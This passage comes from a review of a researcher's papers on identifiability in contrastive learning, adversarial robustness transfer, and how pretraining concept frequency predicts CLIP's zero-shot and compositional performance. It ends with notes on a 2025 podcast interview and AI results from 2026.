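To test this in practice, the team extended 3DIdent to seven object classes and tried to predict each factor from the representation. A perfect score is 1, and guessing the class would score about 0.14.

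| How the copies differ | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rendered again with new hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Pixels recoloured | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Recoloured and small crops | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Rendering the scene again with new hues gave almost exactly the predicted result. Some information about the object's own hue remained, probably because the dataset links hue to the kind of object. Recolouring the pixels, as engineers do in practice, removed hue but also lost much of the class information. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that recolouring creates colour combinations the renderer never produces, and that the network uses other features shared by the two copies as a shortcut. With small crops alone, the network learned the background colour and little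 else. Combining crops with recolouring, which also works well on ImageNet, restored the class information.

They conclude that class is then the only content left. Their scores don't fully support this, since the position of the spotlight could still be predicted with a score of 0.93 under small crops and recolouring.

### How the dissertation joins the papers

Sharma's dissertation, defended in 2024 and published in 2025, presents the three papers in reverse order, starting with the content and style paper, followed by the contrastive learning paper and then the video paper.

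Training with common augmentations tends to preserve class and discard position, hue and rotation, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the representation to locate an object. The same training can recover every factor separately if every factor varies between the two copies of an image. The results differ because the amount of variation differs. Hue still helps to match the copies after a slight change, but not after random recolouring.

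According to the abstract, the assumption behind the second contribution "notably isn't met by augmentations used in practice". An augmentation that changed a teapot into a hare would defeat its purpose. The third contribution proposes natural video as a setting where the assumption can hold. That is plausible for position and size, which the team measured, but objects in video also keep their identity from one frame to the next.

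### From robust representations to robust classifiers

Outside the dissertation, Sharma returned to adversarial examples with a proof. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when a trained network's representation g is kept fixed and one new layer of weights W is added for another task. Sharma and Laura Fee Nern began working together through CoSubmitting Summer, a programme run by the ICLR 2022 diversity chairs.

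Their first theorem bounds how much an attack can raise the new classifier's loss. The bound is the average distance that an attacker can move the representation, multiplied by the size of the weights and a constant that depends on the loss. The second gives a test for a single image. If y is the label the classifier chose and j is any other label, no attack within the limit can change the answer as long as

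‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ minⱼ (f(x)ᵧ − f(x)ⱼ) / ‖Wᵧ − Wⱼ‖

where f(x)ⱼ is the score for label j and Wⱼ is the list of weights behind that score. If "teapot" leads "vase" by 3 points and their weights are a distance of 2 apart, the representation can move by up to 1.5 before "vase" has any chance of winning.

Measuring the average movement of the representation requires no labels, so an engineer can do it before training the new layer. The team measured it for a network adversarially trained on ImageNet. On a set of landscape and street photographs, the movement was 2.75 and accuracy fell from 91.2% to 85.3% under attack. On CIFAR-10, the movement was 15.7 and accuracy fell from 92% to 16%. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, the movement was 53.2 and accuracy fell from 87% to zero.

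The guarantee is conservative. Every image that passed the test withstood the attacks, but so did many that failed it. With a network trained on CIFAR-100 and reused for CIFAR-10, 13.4% of images passed and 42.2% were classified correctly under attack. The theorems also cover only a single new layer on a fixed representation. When Nern and colleagues retrained the whole ImageNet network for CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from about 16% to 38.4%, an increase that could not have been predicted from the earlier measurement.

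### Related work on objects and causes

dblp also lists papers that Sharma co-wrote on three related subjects. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023), with Jack Brady and others, is about representations that keep each object in a scene separate. Two papers led by Sébastien Lachapelle use mechanism sparsity, the assumption that each factor directly affects only a few others. *Jacobian-based Causal Discovery with Nonlinear ICA* (2023), led by Patrik Reizinger, is about working out which factors cause which.

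### Do the proofs explain why the methods work?

Brendel's group has questioned how much these proofs explain. *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) argues that identifiability theory cannot yet account for the practical success of self-supervised learning. Brendel and Klindt co-wrote the paper, so each is partly criticizing his own earlier work. Sharma is not an author.

One proof they criticize is the 2021 proof about contrastive learning, which assumes that the copies differ equally in all directions. Real augmentations, especially large crops, change some factors much more than others. A 2024 proof by Evgenia Rusak and others allows for these differences, but it remains unexplained why networks often fail to learn some factors at all. The proofs also describe the network's final output, while engineers get better results when they discard the last layers after training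 and use an earlier one, which is also unexplained.

The other complaints apply to most of the field. The proofs assume unlimited data and perfect training, and they leave out how engineers initialize and design the network. Reizinger and colleagues say a guarantee matters only if it describes what happens in experiments or helps build a theory that does.

They propose extending the theory rather than abandoning it. They call the extension Singular Identifiability Theory. They want it to start from measured properties of data, as the video paper did, and to account for limited data, how training proceeds and how the network is designed. So far it is a list of research questions, and they describe it as an "umbrella term for a future theory". In defence of the existing theory, they point out that the 2021 proof at least exposed which assumptions were unrealistic, and that scientists already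 use identifiable methods in fields such as neuroscience and genomics.

They also answer the view that larger models and more data make such theory unnecessary. Their claim that the field is moving beyond scale is weak, as it rests partly on personal impressions from a 2024 workshop. They have better evidence for a narrower point, from work by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and others, that more data can seem to improve generalization when the supposedly unfamiliar test cases have become part of the training set.

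## Studies linking training data to generalization, 2023 to 2025

Researchers need to know what a model saw in training to judge whether it copes with unfamiliar inputs. Sharma and his colleagues knew this for their teapot pictures because a program had drawn them, but hardly anyone had checked for models trained on hundreds of millions of web images. Between 2023 and 2025, Sharma published three papers on the subject. Two searched real training sets for the things that appear in the tests, and the other used a small artificial world in which the team decided what the model would see.

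### CLIP and the zero-shot test

CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a representation. Training works like the contrastive learning described above, except that the matching pair is an image and its caption. The trained model can then classify photographs without further examples. An engineer writes descriptions such as "a photo of a teapot" and "a photo of a vase", and the model picks the one whose representation is closest to the photograph's.

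Researchers call this a zero-shot test because the model received no training examples made for the task. In a stricter sense, the term means recognizing things that never appeared in training. If CLIP has seen 50,000 captioned teapots in training, it can pass a teapot test that is zero-shot only in the first sense.

### Counting 4,029 concepts

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues set out to count how often the concepts in standard tests occur in the training data. Sharma was the fourth of eight authors. The team collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, of which 17 were for classification, two for matching pictures with captions, and eight for generating images. Most concepts were class names or nouns, such as "tench" (a fish) or "hat".

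The team then searched five training sets, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs:

1. A program extracted the nouns from every caption, reduced them to their dictionary forms and built an index. For a name of several words, it looked for captions that contained all of them.
2. An image-tagging network called RAM++ marked which concepts each picture showed, with the help of short descriptions written by GPT-4.
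3. The program counted a pair as an example of a concept only if both the caption and the picture contained it.

The third step matters because web captions often don't describe the picture. In YFCC-15M, which comes from the photo site Flickr, 36% of captions shared no detected concept with their picture. In LAION-400M, the largest set, 5% did. The team checked 200 random pairs from each set by hand and found similar shares (40.5% and 7%).

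### Ten times the examples for the same gain

The team compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. On average, CLIP's accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of examples, n:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

Each tenfold increase in n therefore adds the same number of points, b. Suppose b is 10 and a model recognizes a concept 40% of the time after 100 examples. It would need 1,000 examples to reach 50% and 10,000 to reach 60%, so a gain of 20 points requires a hundredfold increase in examples. The phrase "exponential data" in the title refers to this relationship.

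The real slopes differ from model to model. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for concepts grouped by number of training examples. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are network designs.

| Training set and network | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 5.1 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
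| YFCC-15M, ViT-B/16 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

The second column and the last are three tenfold steps apart. The CC-3M model gains about 10 points per step, and the LAION-400M model gains about 6.

The results for concepts with no counted training examples are awkward for the paper's argument. Udandarao and colleagues left these concepts out of their main plots because the counting is noisy, and they say that accuracy on them is much lower. That is true for the small training sets, but with LAION-400M the ViT-B/16 model did about as well on them as on concepts with 1 to 10 counted examples, and a larger model did slightly better on them (60.4% against 58.9%). The most likely explanation is that the search missed examples, because the team set RAM++ to tag an image only at fairly high confidence. In that case, the low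 counts for LAION-400M are unreliable too. If the search did not miss examples, CLIP recognized things that never appeared with their names in its training data.

The evidence on image generators is weaker. Automatic scores for image quality followed the trend, but human ratings from an earlier benchmark were inconsistent, so the team asked six volunteers to judge whether 360 Stable Diffusion portraits looked like the public figures named in the prompts. The portraits' ratings rose with how often a name appeared in the training captions, again roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

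### Is it really the count?

The trend could partly reflect differences in difficulty, since rare concepts can also be harder to tell apart than common ones. It is easier to tell a dog from a cat than a Kentucky warbler from a prairie warbler, however many photographs of each a model has seen.

Udandarao and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that models might be more accurate on common concepts because these probably also have more training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. To check this, they analysed a model trained on a 200-million-pair version of LAION with the 50 million pictures most similar to test images removed. Accuracy dropped a lot, but it still tended to be higher for more common concepts.

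The second check tested whether the trend held outside the mix of concepts typical of the web. Concepts that are common in one web dataset tend to be common in the others (correlations range from 0.63 to 0.97), so the four datasets are not independent tests. The team repeated the analysis on models trained on 30 million computer-generated images and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts, and found the same trend.

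Neither check addresses difficulty. Doing so requires changing how often a model sees the same concepts, which Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) have since done in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*. They sorted a training set into groups of similar pictures, some with more than a million and others with fewer than a thousand. They then drew from each group in proportion to c^α, where c is the group's size. With α = 1, this is ordinary random sampling. With α = 0.2, a group 1,000 times larger than another supplies only about four times as many pictures, because 1,000^0.2 ≈ 4.

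Repeating pictures from the small groups, while keeping the total amount of training fixed, raised accuracy on a test of rare concepts from 36.2% to 46.5%, and on ImageNet from 66.2% to 69.2%. This is much better evidence that exposure itself matters than the web correlations are. It also qualifies the word "exponential", because the model improved on rare concepts without anyone collecting more examples of them.

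### Let It Wag!

Liang and colleagues used Let It Wag!, a test that Udandarao's team had built and named after the long tail of rare concepts in web data. The team picked 290 of the concepts with the lowest counts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and downloaded about 130,000 pictures of them. They took only pictures posted after January 2023, to reduce overlap with the training sets, and checked the labels by hand.

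They tested 40 CLIP-type models on it. All did worse than on ImageNet, though by very different margins:

| Training data | Network | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC-3M | ResNet-50 | 20.1% | 3.7% |
| OpenAI's private set | ViT-B/16 | 68.3% | 37.9% |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/16 | 67.0% | 39.1% |
| LAION-2B | ViT-B/16 | 70.2% | 44.2% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | ViT-B/16 | 70.8% | 46.5% |
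| DataComp-DFN | ViT-B/16 | 76.2% | 56.6% |
| DataComp-DFN | ViT-H/14 | 83.4% | 71.9% |

The paper reports a drop of up to 20 points, but the OpenAI model in the table loses 30. Some of that loss is probably not due to rarity, because many of the 290 concepts are bird species or aircraft types that most people could not tell apart either.

The scores also count against a pessimistic reading of the paper, because better data selection raised them more than extra data did. LAION-2B is about five times the size of LAION-400M but gains only 5 points, about what a log-linear trend would predict. MetaCLIP-400M, which is no larger than LAION-400M but caps the number of examples per topic, gains more than 7. DataComp-DFN, which another model filtered for good matches between image and caption, gains more than 17 with the same network. The largest network came within 12 points of its ImageNet score.

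The newest published results on Let It Wag! are from Liang and colleagues, whose best model scored 52.0%. This is not the highest score, but the model took 299 GPU-hours to train, while OpenAI's ViT-B/16 took about 10,700 and scored 37.9%. There seem to be no published scores for the large general-purpose models of 2026, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains in the systems most people now use.

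### New combinations of familiar objects

Udandarao and colleagues counted concepts one at a time and left combinations as an open question, which Sharma then studied with Thaddäus Wiedemer. If a model can combine concepts it has learned, it doesn't need an example of everything, so combination could reduce the large amount of data it would otherwise need.

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used the same counts to search two standard sets of captioned photographs for test cases whose objects each appeared somewhere in the training data, but never all together in one training example. Depending on the training set, 17–44% of cases met this condition when the task was to find the picture for a caption, and 89–98% when it was to find the caption for a picture. The second range is so high because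 photographs contain many background objects that captions mention inconsistently.

To predict success on a combination, the team took the geometric mean of the counts for its objects. For two objects this is

f = √(n₁ · n₂)

With 10,000 examples of one object and 100 of the other, f is 1,000. Adding 900 examples of the rarer object raises f to about 3,160, while the same increase would take 90,000 more examples of the common one. The rarest object is therefore the bottleneck, and the authors advise balancing training sets.

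The prediction held for all 11 CLIP models tested. The chance that the right answer was among a model's top ten rose steadily with the logarithm of f, and levelled off only where the best models were already near 100%. The models did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones when matching captions to pictures, but slightly worse on new combinations when matching pictures to captions.

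This result is more hopeful than that of the 2024 paper, but the two are compatible, because CLIP can be good at putting common things together even though it is poor at rare ones. But the test is easy. The authors point out that a search engine could find a picture of a dog and a piano by collecting all the dog pictures and keeping those with a piano, without any grasp of how the two relate. They expect that matching properties to the right objects, as in "a red cup beside a white teapot", may be harder to predict. The definition of "new" is also broad, since a photograph with five objects counts as a new combination even if every pair of them appeared together in training.

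According to the paper, Wiedemer and Sharma led and coordinated the project and did the final analysis with input from Ameya Prabhu. Sharma collected the data with input from Wiedemer and Prabhu. All three wrote the text, and Wiedemer made the figure with help from the other two. Brendel and Bethge took part in discussions.

### An experiment with coloured blocks

Sharma had already worked on an experiment in which the researchers chose which combinations a model saw, whereas nobody chooses them in web data. In *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer questions about computer-drawn blocks, such as "Are any rubber cylinders visible?" Sharma was a joint senior author.

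Each block has a size, a colour, a material and a shape. The team picked 29 pairs of properties and, for each, built a separate training set that left the pair out of both the pictures and the questions. A training set might include rubber cubes and metal cylinders but no rubber cylinders. The team then measured the gap between a model's accuracy on the missing pair and on pairs it had seen.

More training data improved the models overall but did not close the gap, which settled at 5 to 6 points on average. Greater diversity did reduce it. Two materials and three shapes give a model only six combinations to learn from, and for missing pairs of that kind the gap stayed at 7 to 14 points. Eight colours and three shapes give 24 combinations, and with 16 or more the gap was usually close to zero.

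The comparison was flawed because the diverse pairs always involved colour, which might simply be easy. The team repeated it with only colour and shape, varying the number of combinations the model saw from 4 to 24. The gap again shrank as the number grew. When the size of the training set is fixed, more combinations mean fewer examples of each, so the improvement cannot be explained by the model seeing more examples of each combination.

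This supports a causal claim, which correlations across web data could not do, but only for pictures of blocks with four properties. The main model was already old, and its object detector, trained on other pictures, may already have learned something about shapes.

### Does scale bring compositional generalization?

Later experiments have mostly also found that more data alone is not enough for generalization. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, and varied the number of images and the number of combinations separately. The networks handled new combinations better when trained on more colours, shapes and pairings, but not when trained on more images of the same combinations.

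They also worked out why diversity helps. When the training data is varied enough, the network tends to represent an object as a sum, with one list of numbers for the colour and another for the shape. The representation of a red teapot is then

red teapot = red cup − white cup + white teapot

and the network can handle it without having seen one. Uselis and colleagues proved that if the representation has this form exactly, two combinations per property value are enough to get all the others right.

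Uselis and colleagues then looked for this structure in CLIP and in DINO, a family of models trained on images without captions. Both did better than chance on new combinations, but far from perfectly. This seems to conflict with the conclusion of Wiedemer and colleagues that CLIP learns to separate objects and recombine them. But Uselis and colleagues tested properties of a single object, while Wiedemer's team tested several objects in one scene, and CLIP may well be better at the second task. Most combinations of adjective and noun, such as "melted apple", are also rare or missing in web data, even in LAION-400M.

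Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) challenged the focus on data more strongly in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*. They trained several image generators on the same pictures, changing only the design. Generators that predict continuous values could draw new combinations of features, such as a blond man who isn't smiling, after training on other combinations. MaskGIT, which picks from a fixed list of image pieces, usually could not, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers made it predict continuous values instead. Leaving out a random tenth of the labels was also typically enough to make some combinations fail.

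Udandarao and colleagues had expected the need for exponentially more data to hold regardless of design or training method, and they found the same trend in two improved versions of CLIP. Farid and colleagues did not directly refute this, since they studied generators and combinations. Still, their result makes it risky to treat the slope of the trend as a fixed property of learning from data.

### The November 2025 interview

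Sharma discussed this work in an interview on Neurometric's podcast, but there seems to be no public transcript. The episode notes, Neurometric's *Benchmarking Generalization* (2025), list the subjects but not his arguments. The subjects include why language models still fail in novel situations, and why breakthroughs such as curing cancer need more than additional inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on an answer. In the company's newsletter, the claim is that scaling "compute alone" will not produce breakthroughs in cancer *prediction*, so his exact claim is uncertain.

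Sharma's papers suggest that a model's abilities depend on what it saw in training. If so, longer thinking can help the model use that knowledge better but cannot supply what is missing. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is consistent with this view. It studies models that have learned a fact but fail to draw conclusions from it. In one well-known case, a model learns that A is B and then cannot say what B is. Extra computation is a natural remedy there because the model already has the fact.

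AI results in the year after the interview weakened the case for doubting that AI could produce breakthroughs. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. But a computer can check a proof within the same system that wrote it, so a model can keep trying until one passes, and medicine has no equivalent check. When OpenAI's GPT-6 models designed new proteins that autumn, about 11% of the designs bound to their targets, and laboratory tests were needed to identify them. A protein that binds to its target is also still far from being a cure. The mathematical results came from newer models too, so they don't show what extra thinking time alone would have achieved. If the notes report Sharma's view of cancer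 correctly, it still looks reasonable, but a similar claim about mathematics would now look wrong.

Sharma does not appear to have published any views on AI risk or governance, on LessWrong or elsewhere.
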